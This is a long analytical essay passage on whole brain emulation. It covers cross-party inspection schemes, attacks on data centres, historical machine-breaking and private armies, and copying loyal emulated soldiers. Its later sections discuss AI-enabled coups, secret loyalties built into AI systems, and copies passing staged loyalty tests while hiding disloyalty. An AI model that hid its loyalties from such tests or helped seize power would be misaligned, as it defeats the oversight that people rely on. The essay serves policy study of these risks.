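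*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. AI developers have made a lot of progress without brain scans, so the extra danger may now be fairly small. But their progress has also weakened the argument for hurrying, because they have filled data centres with hardware that owners could quickly switch to running emulations, and they are adding more. Each year that the neuroscience takes makes the slow start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for less likely.

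### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman also proposes a way for sides that distrust each other to enforce an agreement. He imagines two states that want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. They set up inspection teams with copies from both. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. The members all see the same sensor feeds, and each has a separate way to alert the outside world. Messages are short and public, so it is hard to hide a code in them. Regular resets to a saved state keep the inspectors from taking home information that would help in an attack.

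Inspection alone would not have prevented the war in the worked example, because neither side was hiding anything. Inspection could help if emulations agreed to limit their growth and inspectors could confirm their compliance. Suppose a treaty kept the human chance of winning at 40 per cent, which leaves room for a deal in the table. If emulations broke the treaty and doubled their forces every month, the human chance would fall to 30 per cent in about 19 days. An inspector would have plenty of time to raise the alarm, but a parliament would have very little time to decide what to do, so humans would need to agree on their response in advance.

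Biological humans would also be too slow to serve on the teams, so they would have to send emulations of people they trusted and hope that these stayed loyal. Shulman's methods for keeping copies loyal are to test them in staged situations and replace them before their values change. Bradley and Saad's objections to what OpenMind did to Emma would apply to much of this.

The host state could also pause an inspector before she sent a warning, if it controlled the computer she ran on. The teams could guard against this by reporting every few seconds, so that silence would serve as an alarm. It would be harder to verify what the inspectors saw. If engineers can stage a situation convincingly enough to test an inspector's loyalty, the host could use the same methods to fake a harmless factory. Each team would need sealed computers and sensors that both sides had checked, and probably some biological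 humans to walk around and count the buildings.

An inspector whose memory has been reset since last month can't notice that a factory has doubled in size, unless the team keeps records. A host worried about spying would want those records to contain as little as possible.

Even perfect inspectors can only report a breach, so someone else has to enforce the agreement. Shulman suggests that these arrangements could be scaled up to join many superorganisms into a single world authority. If its army and police also had mixed units, neither population would have a separate force it could use to break its promises. This would solve the commitment problem, but Shulman warns that a force of identical copies could enforce a permanent totalitarian state as easily as a liberal constitution. Both populations would also have to give up their separate forces at about the same time, since whichever disarmed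 first would have only the other's promise to protect it.

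## Attacks on data centres

Until the two populations merged their forces, each would have to consider how the other might attack it. Biological humans live almost everywhere on land, while emulations would live in a limited number of buildings that depend on power lines, cooling systems and network cables. No emulations exist, so the evidence comes from attacks on other machines. In 2026 data centres became targets in both a war and a protest movement, and English workers broke machines two centuries earlier.

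### What an attack would do to the residents

If the power fails in a building where an emulated translator lives, the chips lose the contents of their working memory and she stops without feeling anything. When the power returns, an operator loads her last saved state and she carries on from there. If her machine saves her every five subjective minutes, as Hanson expects, she loses only the end of a conversation. But if her colleagues in other buildings run at 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour power cut lasts about six weeks for them, which is long enough to finish her project and find her clients another translator.

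A fire or an explosion can destroy an emulated person's saved states along with the machine she runs on. She dies if no copy of her file exists elsewhere. If there is a copy in another city, an operator there can restart her, and she loses only what she has experienced since that copy was made.

An intruder can steal computing time without damaging anything, by running his own programs on the chips that run an emulated translator. She then slows down or stops for a while, which could be fatal if she earns a subsistence wage. If she earns $4.10 an hour and her machine costs $4 an hour to rent, losing one working hour in forty leaves her unable to pay the rent, and her landlord may switch her off.

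If someone steals a copy of the translator's file and runs it, she is unharmed and may not know it happened. The victim is the copy, a second person with all her memories who wakes up on a stranger's computer. Gizmodo lists illegal copying among the dangers to digital minds, along with instant erasure and unwanted editing. Sandberg told the site that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. Both could easily be true of a captive copy.

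| Attack | If a recent backup exists elsewhere | If no backup exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | A pause, and the loss of a few minutes' memories | The same, provided the building's storage survives |
| Destruction of equipment | A pause, and the loss of all memories since the backup | Death |
| Theft of computing time | A slower life or a pause | The same, or death if the landlord deletes the file |
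| Theft of a copy | Captivity for the copy | Captivity for the copy |

Backups protect against fire but make theft more likely. If each storage site has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft each year, an emulation with files at ten sites has a nearly 10 per cent chance each year of having one stolen. Encryption would help as long as the thief didn't also get the key, but if the only key were lost, the backups would be unusable.

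### When sabotage becomes killing

In a hypothetical attack, a saboteur burns down a data centre with two residents, Ana and Ben, who both run at human speed. Ana has a day-old backup in another city and Ben has none. If emulations are people, the saboteur has killed Ben. His original scan might still exist, but if it is thirty years old, running it would start someone who had never met Ben's friends, and they would hardly feel that he had survived.

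Ana seems to have suffered something more like a concussion. She wakes up with no memory of the fire or the day before it. But her case differs from Ben's only in the age of the file. There is no obvious point between one day and thirty years at which restoring an old file stops counting as survival, so a legislature would have to choose one.

The choice is harder when an emulation runs faster than a biological human. If Ana had been running at 1,000 times human speed, her day-old backup would be 2.7 subjective years out of date. She might have married since then, or changed her mind about whether she wanted to be restored. Some people would still call the loss of those years severe amnesia. Others would think the woman who lived through them had died and a younger woman with the same childhood had taken her place.

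Any copies Ana had made since the backup would have no file, so restoring her would bring back one person where there had been several. In Hanson's scenario, where most emulations are copies who exist for a few hours, a daily backup would miss nearly everyone in the building. Most of them would have expected to end that day, so the saboteur might have taken only an hour or two of life from each. That is a smaller loss than Ben's, but the copies had agreed only to end when their work was done.

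Lost time alone is a poor measure of the harm such an attack does. If 10,000 residents running at 1,000 times human speed each lose a day, they lose about 27,000 subjective years between them, or some 340 human lifetimes. But residents restored from an old backup lose their memory of a period they did live through, and they still have the rest of their lives ahead of them, which death would have taken away. The attack on Ben is worse in that respect, even though he was only one person.

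Whether Ana survives also depends on what other people do after the fire, because somebody has to provide a machine to run her file and pay for it. In comments to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked when an emulation should be switched off, and whether the alternative was to store it indefinitely. A file that nobody will ever run is hard to distinguish from a dead person. The saboteur could therefore become a killer years later because an insurance company refused a claim. A law that required landlords to contribute to a restoration fund would avoid this and give residents a reason to report a landlord who skimped on backups.

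A saboteur probably wouldn't know which emulations had backups. He would be like an arsonist who hopes a house is empty, and many legal systems would hold that arsonist responsible for the death of anyone inside. He might also believe that emulations feel nothing, and therefore think he had only destroyed computers.

### The cost of spreading out

Hanson's emulations live close together because distance slows down their conversations. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back. Two minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience this as a ten-second wait for every reply. They could still exchange written messages, but a firm whose staff had to work this way would lose business to one whose staff shared a building. Living close together also makes many emulations dependent on the same substation and cooling plant, so a fault in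 either could stop them all without damaging any chips.

Sending a backup out of the city takes time too. At one byte per synapse, an emulation with about 170 trillion synapses has a 170-terabyte file, which takes 57 minutes to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second line. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences more than a month in that time. If only 1 per cent of the file has changed since the last backup, sending the changes takes 34 seconds, or about nine subjective hours. Saving every five subjective minutes is much easier inside the building, but a fire there could destroy the backup along with the machine.

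Restoring everyone also takes spare machines. Emulations spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware, so a machine that costs $4 an hour to run might cost $2 an hour to leave idle. One spare for every ten residents would add 20 cents an hour to each resident's costs, which is twice the margin of a translator who earns $4.10 an hour. Landlords who kept no spares could undercut those who did, and the lack of spares wouldn't show until they were needed.

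Running emulations more slowly lets the reserve of spare machines support more of them. If costs fall in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, one spare machine could run ten restored residents at a tenth of their usual speed. They would fall behind their competitors, but they would be alive, and those who normally run at 1,000 times human speed would still run at 100 times human speed.

*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American blog post about Hanson's book, argues that a population living in a few giant cities would be extremely vulnerable in war, and that "a few big bombs" could destroy all of it. Emulations might be better than biological humans at dealing with dangers such as nuclear weapons and global warming. The post suggests that this vulnerability to attack could outweigh that advantage, but calls the calculation murky.

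The argument is sound for minds that are running during a bombing, but weaker for copy families. One file for each of Hanson's thousand leading families would come to 170,000 terabytes, which would fit on fewer than 6,000 high-capacity tapes, few enough to carry in a van. A separate file for each of a billion members would take a million times as much storage, though saving only the differences between relatives would reduce this considerably. Ensuring that every family survived would therefore be cheap, but saving every individual would be expensive.

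Backup tapes in a distant vault would do little to protect emulations if the attackers controlled all the remaining computers, because the attackers would be unlikely to run the backups. To make extinction improbable, emulations would need computers in places that the attackers could neither destroy nor occupy, preferably in countries whose governments regarded emulations as citizens.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

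Iran's attack on Amazon facilities in the Gulf was the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the drones had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that water from fire suppression had done further harm (Fortune, 2026). The losses at one site included 14 racks of servers, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

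AWS divides each region into availability zones, physically separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. But the attack put two of the UAE's three zones out of action and impaired one in Bahrain, which defeated the usual recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers were responsible for keeping backups further away. The zones were a good defence against accidents, which seldom hit two sites in the same week, but an enemy can choose to hit both.

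AWS's updates suggest that the zones failed at different times, although TeleGeography describes their loss as simultaneous. According to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026), objects struck one zone at 4.30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March. (RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because AWS gave the time as 4.30 a.m. Pacific time.) AWS reported a power fault in another zone at 10.46 the next morning. The eighteen hours between the strike and this report would have been two subjective years for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. Residents of the second zone could have left if the network was still working and somebody abroad had spare machines.

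At the end of April, AWS expected several more months of disruption, and Tech Newsday estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year. But on 15 September, 198 days after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored exclusively in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was by then effectively offline, with damage across several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses in both countries.

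If emulations had lived in the UAE zone that AWS could not restore, those with no backup elsewhere would have died on 1 March, and their friends would have waited more than six months to find out. Others might have had a good backup but no machine to run it on. If one of them had previously run at 1,000 times human speed and restarted in September, she would have returned to a society that was 542 subjective years older. Her language might have changed in that time, and any contract she had signed would be long out of date.

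Keeping a backup in the neighbouring country would not have been much safer, because Iran hit both the UAE and Bahrain on the same day. A backup needs to be somewhere the same enemy is unlikely to attack. Even between these two countries, though, signals take a few milliseconds to make the round trip, which the fastest minds would experience as a wait of several seconds.

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately, and suggests three reasons, none of which involves hostility to computers or AI as such. Strikes would damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and impose costs on American technology companies. They could disrupt or reveal services that the American and Israeli armed forces relied on, although Iran probably didn't know whether those sites hosted any. They would also interrupt banking and payments, making ordinary people feel the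 effects of the war.

The legal problem would be much more serious if the data centre housed emulations. According to RUSI, the conditions for lawfully attacking a site with both military and civilian uses include that the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and the work can move between sites, so an attacker can't easily tell what it would be hitting. In an emulated city, soldiers and civilians could run on the same racks. An attacker who assumed that everyone had a backup would count the civilians as temporarily interrupted, not killed, and might decide that the strike was proportionate.

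AWS advised customers to move their work out of the conflict area, and in September it told them to abandon the damaged region. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE was considering putting data centres underground. RUSI asks whether governments are ready for other countries to depend on data centres in their territory. Emulations moved out of a conflict area in this way would be refugees. Given enough capacity, a million of them could arrive over a cable in a few hours or days, and the host country would have to decide whether to run them, how fast, and whether they could vote.

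### Computing time as property

The attackers who damaged data centres in the Gulf did not need to break into a computer. Eckersley and Sandberg, however, argue that much of the risk from emulation depends on whether owners can stop others from stealing their computing time.

The argument is plausible because an emulation with a stolen computer has nearly everything it needs. Someone who steals rifles still has to recruit, feed and train soldiers, but a thief with one trained soldier's file and enough stolen chips can have an army as soon as the copying finishes. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents. At 20,000 chips per mind, that would run only 20 emulations. After the thousandfold fall in costs that would make emulations competitive with human workers, it would run 20,000, all of which could be copies of one talented programmer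 trying to steal more computers.

While property rights hold, a state that wants more emulations has to build or buy the machines, which takes time and is difficult to hide. In the example of preventive war above, emulations whose forces doubled every month needed almost four months to become much stronger than their opponents. A group that could take control of other people's computers on a large scale might gain the same advantage in a weekend. Inspectors who counted factories and power stations would see nothing unusual, because the chips would not have moved and would use about as much electricity as before.

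Property rights don't have to be perfectly enforced. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and owners mostly treat this as an expense. Unlike a mined coin, an emulation running on a hijacked computer could go on to hijack others, so the important question is whether owners can find and remove intruders faster than the intruders can take over new machines. Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that computers running emulations could be kept secure, but draw only tentative conclusions from them. Emulated guards could watch for intruders at 1,000 times human speed, although the intruders might be just as fast.

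An aggressor would be more tempted to seize a rival's data centre than to bomb it, because seizing it would strengthen the aggressor as well as weaken the rival. Owners who expected to lose a data centre might therefore wipe its machines first. Some residents would want them to, since Hanson expects emulations to dread the theft of their files, and a resident with a safe backup elsewhere would lose little. A resident without a backup would face either death or the risk of captivity, and the owner might make that choice for her.

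Good computer security wouldn't protect a data centre from physical attack, as the strikes in the Gulf showed. An owner's right to computing time is worth little if the state can't protect the building or its power supply.

### Machine-breaking in England

People who break machines don't necessarily object to machines. The Luddites, English textile workers whose name now stands for hostility to technology, started smashing knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, more than two centuries after the frame was invented. The knitters there complained about pay, untrained labour and employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the customary terms. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". In Yorkshire, the workers who finished woollen cloth objected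 more directly to the technology, and attacked machines that replaced their skill. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 are better evidence that new machines can cause unrest. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England relied on threshing grain by hand for much of their winter income, and threshing machines took that work away. Rioters broke the machines, burned hayricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". They also demanded higher wages, so the machines were only part of their grievance.

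The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), estimated how large that part was. They identified parishes with threshing machines from newspaper advertisements and compared these with records of nearly 3,000 incidents. Riots were about twice as likely in parishes with the machines, but farmers might have bought them in places that were already troubled. To test this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soil suited wheat, the grain that early machines threshed best, and it predated any dispute over wages. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines were an important cause. The inference would be weaker if wheat-growing areas were prone to unrest for some other reason, such as a shortage of winter work.

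The same study found less rioting where labourers had other jobs available. The machines had a larger effect where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, had already made people poorer. This is only an analogy for emulations, but it is a discouraging one for biological humans who lose their jobs, because in Hanson's scenario they would have no others to go to. Those who owned shares would still have an income, but a tenant with no savings would be much like a labourer who had lost both his winter work and his grazing rights.

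The Swing rioters are not known to have killed anyone, although the authorities hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds more. The Luddites were less restrained, and some of them shot and killed William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner, in April 1812. Both groups could easily break machines without hurting anyone, which would be harder in an attack on a data centre where emulated people lived.

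### Opposition to data centres in 2026

Most of the opposition to data centres in 2026 was peaceful. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a report by the Soufan Center, which studies political violence, cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built locally. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. In the report's sample of social media posts, the main complaints were about electricity and water. The report also found threatening language in hundreds of posts and comments, a small fraction of the total. Most of the direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, but some were against people.

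On 6 April, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data centre, found 13 bullet holes in his front door and a note reading "No Data Centers". Heatmap described this as the third incident of the year to suggest that anger over data centres could turn violent. It is unclear from the note whether the writer objected to AI or to having a data centre in the neighbourhood.

Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, his writings opposed AI and warned of human extinction. If the allegations are true, the attack can fairly be called "anti-AI". The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data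 Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that a group he had joined, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, distanced itself from the attack.

The label fits other cases less well. Police charged five people with plotting to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June. Prosecutors say the online group involved had complained about data centres using up communities' water, but also about government corruption and the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the two attacks in April do not by themselves establish a unified movement.

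In the Netherlands, activists from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw liquid-filled balloons at a Microsoft data centre in July. The Soufan Center reports that they objected to its electricity use and to the undemocratic power of a few very rich people. Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest over a Microsoft data centre turned violent, and seized break-in tools and suspected stolen goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. The coalition behind that protest, Stop Dirty Data Centers, wanted a halt to the expansion of AI data centres. Its name and demand suggest both environmental concerns and concerns about AI.

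The most serious act of alleged sabotage was an explosion and fire on 21 June that damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, which supplies a nearby data centre. Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026) puts the damage at nearly $148,000. A grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man on five charges, including arson and burglary, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. He suffered severe burns and called the emergency services himself. The utility told investigators that he was not an employee, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). Neither outlet reports a motive. The target may have been the data centre, the utility or something else, so it would be premature to count the explosion as an attack on AI.

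Local officials have faced much of the anger. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats over a data centre that her board had voted against. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to officials around the country and arrests of residents at public meetings. A terrorism researcher quoted by the Miami Herald expects violence to shift towards local officials as executives hire guards and companies lock down their sites. The officials' addresses are public, and they have no security detail. In an emulation economy, the equivalent targets might be the biological humans who approve new buildings or maintain the power lines, and who could not be restored from backups if they were killed.

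Peaceful opposition has so far slowed construction much more than sabotage has. The Miami Herald cites a finding that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects in a few months of 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced every incumbent who was up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. These methods depend on opponents having enough votes to influence decisions. If emulations outnumbered biological humans and voted on equal terms, the residents of a town like Festus could lose every election about its data centres. The Soufan Center already finds anger online about AI decisions that people see as undemocratic.

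Emulations living in data centres would also change what local residents could fairly demand. A town that refuses permission for a data centre in 2026 inconveniences a company, because no persons live there. If emulations needed the building to live in, refusing permission would be closer to banning housing or limiting births, and cutting off the power would be an assault on everyone inside. The emulations could also vote against the building's opponents, testify in court or retaliate.

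Today's data centres house no emulated people, so it is also hard to infer how their opponents would treat emulations. Someone willing to damage an empty building might be horrified at hurting people in an occupied one. But biological humans who agreed with Caplan that emulations feel no more pain than shredded paper would see the building as empty. They could burn it with 10,000 residents inside and think they had shown the same restraint as the Swing rioters, while the residents' surviving relatives would call it a massacre. Emulations living near people with this view would want armed guards, and might not trust police run by biological humans to provide them.

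## Private security and corporate armies

How much those guards would alarm the neighbours depends on what they could do and whose orders they took. People would have more reason to fear a mercenary regiment, which could capture their town, than a night watchman, even though both work for pay.

### Guards, contractors and armies

*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". Anyone else has a right to use force only as far as the state permits. An armed group is compatible with this monopoly only if the state has given it permission and could take that permission back. An official can cancel a bank guard's licence, and the guard will hand in his pistol. If a firm's soldiers could defeat the police who came for their weapons, cancelling their licence would not disarm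 them, and the state would have lost its monopoly there.

| Type of force | What it does | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Control entry to a site and hold off intruders until the police arrive | The client, within ordinary criminal law |
| Private military company | Sells military services such as training, convoy escort and sometimes combat | The client, usually a government, under a contract |
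| Private army | Fights, and can seize and hold ground | Its owner |
| Protection agency | Defends paying customers, and may also judge their disputes and punish offenders | Its customers, for as long as they can take their money elsewhere |

Private guards leave the state's monopoly on force intact, and so does a private military company if the government can end its contract and disarm it. A private army breaks the monopoly, as does a protection agency that punishes people on its own authority.

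Lawmakers have found it hard to separate guard services from private armies. In March 1893, Congress barred the federal government from employing anyone who worked for the Pinkerton Detective Agency "or similar agency", as quoted in a decision by GAO, the government's audit office. An appeals court later took this to cover firms that hired out "mercenary, quasi-military forces", according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2006), but the court declined to define "quasi-military". The federal purchasing rule *37.109 Services of quasi-military armed forces* adds only that a firm selling guard services isn't a quasi-military force just because its guards are armed.

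That vagueness does little harm as long as turning guards into soldiers takes months. But a firm whose emulated guards worked through robot bodies could load emulated soldiers into the same bodies within minutes if it kept their files on site. An inspector would therefore have to check the stored files and the armoury as well as the guards on duty.

### Why a landlord might want its own troops

Public police would seem very slow to emulations in a data centre. If a patrol car takes ten minutes to arrive, residents running at 1,000 times human speed experience the wait as nearly a week. A network intruder could finish before a human dispatcher had written down the address. But a government can employ emulations too. If an emulation running at human speed costs $4 an hour, ten minutes of an officer running 1,000 times faster costs about $670, provided the police are allowed to use the building's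 machines in an emergency. Fast minds help much less in a physical fight, because thinking faster doesn't reduce the inertia of a robot's limbs.

The police might also refuse to treat the residents as people. If the law classes a fire that kills 10,000 emulations as property damage, a police chief may send one car. A landlord could respond by hiring guards with orders to shoot. But many countries let people kill to save a life but not to save property, so under the same law a guard who shot an arsonist could face a murder charge. Armed guards can't make up for the missing legal status, which a legislature would have to grant. The police would then have the same duty to emulations as to other residents.

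The best reason for private protection is the amount of money an outage would lose. If 10,000 residents run at 1,000 times human speed, their machines cost $40 million an hour, and the residents have to earn at least that much to cover it. Keeping a hundred human guards on duty around the clock at $50 an hour each would cost about $44 million a year. The guards would pay for themselves by preventing one 66-minute outage a year.

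This justifies hiring many guards, but it's a weak argument for an army. Guards could not have stopped the drones that hit the Gulf data centres in 2026. A landlord could buy air defences, but these would also protect its neighbours and rivals, who would have no reason to contribute, which is the usual argument for funding defence through taxes. And if a firm bought missiles and recruited enough troops to hold the local power station, people in the town outside could reasonably think it was preparing for war, and might attack before the firm was ready.

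### Data-centre security in 2026

In 2026, data centre operators use ordinary commercial security rather than private armies. They typically put up a fence with cameras and barriers that will stop a lorry. Staff enter one at a time through doors that require a badge and a fingerprint or iris scan, and some of the racks are in locked cages. A small team of guards, often from a contractor, monitors the cameras. Their job is mostly to notice intruders, delay them and call the police.

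These measures suit the usual threats, which are thieves, trespassers and dishonest employees, but do less against attacks from further away. The Arizona substation that exploded in June belonged to a utility and stood outside any data centre's fence. American law generally bars private companies from jamming or shooting down drones, so data centre operators have to rely on the government to do it.

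American nuclear power stations have much stronger private forces. Their guards carry rifles, and a federal regulator stages mock attacks to test whether the guards can hold off a small, well-armed group. The firm pays the guards, but the regulator sets the standard and can shut the site. If emulations lived in data centres, this would be a more natural model for protecting them than an army.

### Three firms that armed themselves

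The English East India Company was founded in 1600 to trade in Asia, and its army also began as a handful of guards at its trading posts, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The army started to grow in the 1740s, when Britain and France carried their rivalry to India. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. The next year the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, so it could pay its soldiers by taxing the people it ruled. By the early 19th century it had 250,000 men, a larger army than many countries had, and by the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

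The British government left the Company largely alone while the profits lasted. At one time, customs duties on Company imports supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. A state that drew a similar share of its revenue from the owners of emulation data centres might also leave them largely alone, and it would have less time to reverse that policy. Growing from 250 guards to 250,000 soldiers takes about ten doublings, which would take about ten months at the growth rate Hanson expects of an emulation economy.

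The Company's own soldiers brought its rule to an end. The National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* puts the Bengal Army at 159,000 men in 1857, 135,000 of them Indian. They had poor pay, little chance of promotion and increasingly contemptuous officers. Then a rumour spread that their new rifle cartridges were greased with pig and cow fat, which would offend both Muslims and Hindus. The army jailed 85 cavalrymen who refused to use the cartridges, and on 10 May their comrades broke them out. The mutiny affected all ten of the Bengal Army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 infantry regiments, when only 35,000 British soldiers were in the subcontinent. The Company's separate armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed out of it, which helped the British to win. The Crown then took over the government of India and what remained of the Company's forces.

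The Company's directors controlled a huge army for a century, but only while the soldiers were willing to obey. The British state could legally have restrained the Company throughout that time, but it took full control only after a disaster.

In 1892, Henry Clay Frick, who ran Andrew Carnegie's steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania, locked out its unionised workers. He built a fence topped with barbed wire and hired 300 Pinkerton agents so that he could reopen with replacements. The agents came up the river at night on two barges, carrying Winchester rifles and badges that described them as watchmen. Many had signed on for $2.50 a day without knowing what the job was. On 6 July, thousands of workers and their families met them at the landing. After several hours of shooting, many of the agents refused to keep fighting, and the whole force surrendered late that afternoon.

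*1892 Homestead Strike*, a history by the American union federation AFL-CIO, counts seven workers and three Pinkerton detectives dead. The Samuel Gompers Papers, a university project, lists six workers and two detectives killed on the day of the fighting and adds that some of the wounded died later, which may explain the difference.

Frick's private force lost within a day, but he got his mill back because the governor sent in the National Guard, which won almost without fighting. The AFL-CIO puts the Guard's strength at 8,500, and other accounts put it at about 6,000. The company restarted production under the troops' protection, and the union's national membership fell from 24,000 to 8,000 by 1895. A landlord who can count on the government in this way has little use for a private army. Landlords would be most tempted to build one where the voters or the soldiers were on the other side.

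Congress responded with the ban of 1893, but it covered only the government's own hiring, so private firms could still employ Pinkertons. In Pennsylvania, coal companies went on paying for a private police force whose officers held state commissions, the last of which did not expire until 1931.

The Russian government lost control of a force that it paid for. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the Wagner Group, a private military company, in 2014, although Russian law prohibited such companies. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and for years the Kremlin denied any link to it. Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) recounts how Vladimir Putin then announced that the state had fully provided for the group. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* quotes his figure of 86.262 billion roubles (almost $1 billion) for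 pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. Another 110.179 billion roubles went on insurance.

Putin made this announcement three days after Wagner's mutiny. In June 2023 the Defence Ministry had ordered the group's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control over them. He refused. On 24 June his men occupied Rostov-on-Don, the headquarters of Russia's southern forces, and an armoured column drove towards Moscow. Estimates of their number range from 8,000 to 25,000. They shot down several aircraft and killed at least 13 Russian servicemen. The president of Belarus then negotiated a settlement, and the column turned round after about a day. Prigozhin died two months later when his plane blew up, and Wagner shrank from tens of thousands of fighters to about 5,000.

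Weber describes how rulers made armies depend on them personally by feeding and equipping the soldiers from their own granaries and armouries. The Russian state supplied Prigozhin's soldiers in roughly this way, but thousands of them still followed him, the commander who had recruited them, when he marched on Moscow. He seems to have expected part of the regular army to join him too, and when it didn't, he had little chance of holding the city even if he reached it.

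### Copying a loyal soldier

In each of these cases, the armed men had a say in what happened. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. An owner who could copy soldiers might remove that check.

Shulman proposes staged tests and regular replacement to keep copies loyal, and these methods would work for soldiers too. The owner would test copies of one saved file, watch the emulation software directly for signs of what they want, and then start every soldier from that file. Shulman thinks an owner or government could staff an army, a police force and a civil service this way, with as many as one such copy for every other resident.

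Suppose each of 1,000 unrelated soldiers has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. Their commander should expect about 200 refusals, and somebody will almost certainly warn the newspapers beforehand. If the 1,000 are instead fresh copies of one such soldier and all see the same thing, they will tend to decide alike, so there is about an 80 per cent chance that none of them refuse and a 20 per cent chance that they all do.

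The owner can also find out in advance whether the copies will obey. If a candidate's copies obey in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate of refusal is probably below 0.1 per cent, provided the trials were realistic. At one subjective hour each, the trials would cost $12,000. A general can't test human soldiers this way, because they would remember the first order to shoot civilians.

The method's most serious weakness is that the copied soldiers are all alike, so an argument or insult that turned one would turn them all. In 1857 the British won partly because many of the Company's other soldiers had little in common with the mutineers of the Bengal Army. An enemy who stole the file could also run the same 3,000 trials to look for whatever makes the soldier change sides. Frequent replacement is another weakness, because a guard who starts afresh every week never gets to know the building's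 tenants and won't notice that one of the cleaners is new.

An owner also has to trust whoever ran the tests. Forethought, writing mainly about AI systems more capable than human experts, warns that the head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty to himself, which each generation of systems would pass on to the next. With emulations, a technician could choose a candidate who was secretly loyal to the technician, or the candidate might be a spy who had guessed that the staged situations were tests. Copying that candidate would also copy the disloyalty, whereas Prigozhin had to persuade his men one by one, over years.

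Copying emulated minds provides soldiers but not weapons or robot bodies. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, perhaps falling below $1 with mass production. If the mind costs another $4 an hour, 10,000 soldiers would cost about $1.9 billion a year, before ammunition. With bodies at $1 an hour, the total would fall to about $440 million, less than half of what Russia spent on Wagner's pay. Many large firms could afford that, but they would still need factories, which inspectors can see. Forethought points out that governments have so far been able to stop private armies because building one is slow and visible, and that automated design and manufacturing could make it faster and easier to hide.

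A coup needs fewer soldiers than a war. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. An owner who only wants obedience might not wait for emulations, since other AI systems will probably be cheaper.

Governments could also use the same tests. Before licensing a guard force, an inspector could order a copy of each guard to take part in a staged massacre, and refuse the licence if a copy obeyed. A guard who can't tell a real order from a test has a reason to refuse both. The test would wrong the copies in some of the ways that OpenMind wronged Emma, though it would be much milder if it were brief and the guard had agreed to it.

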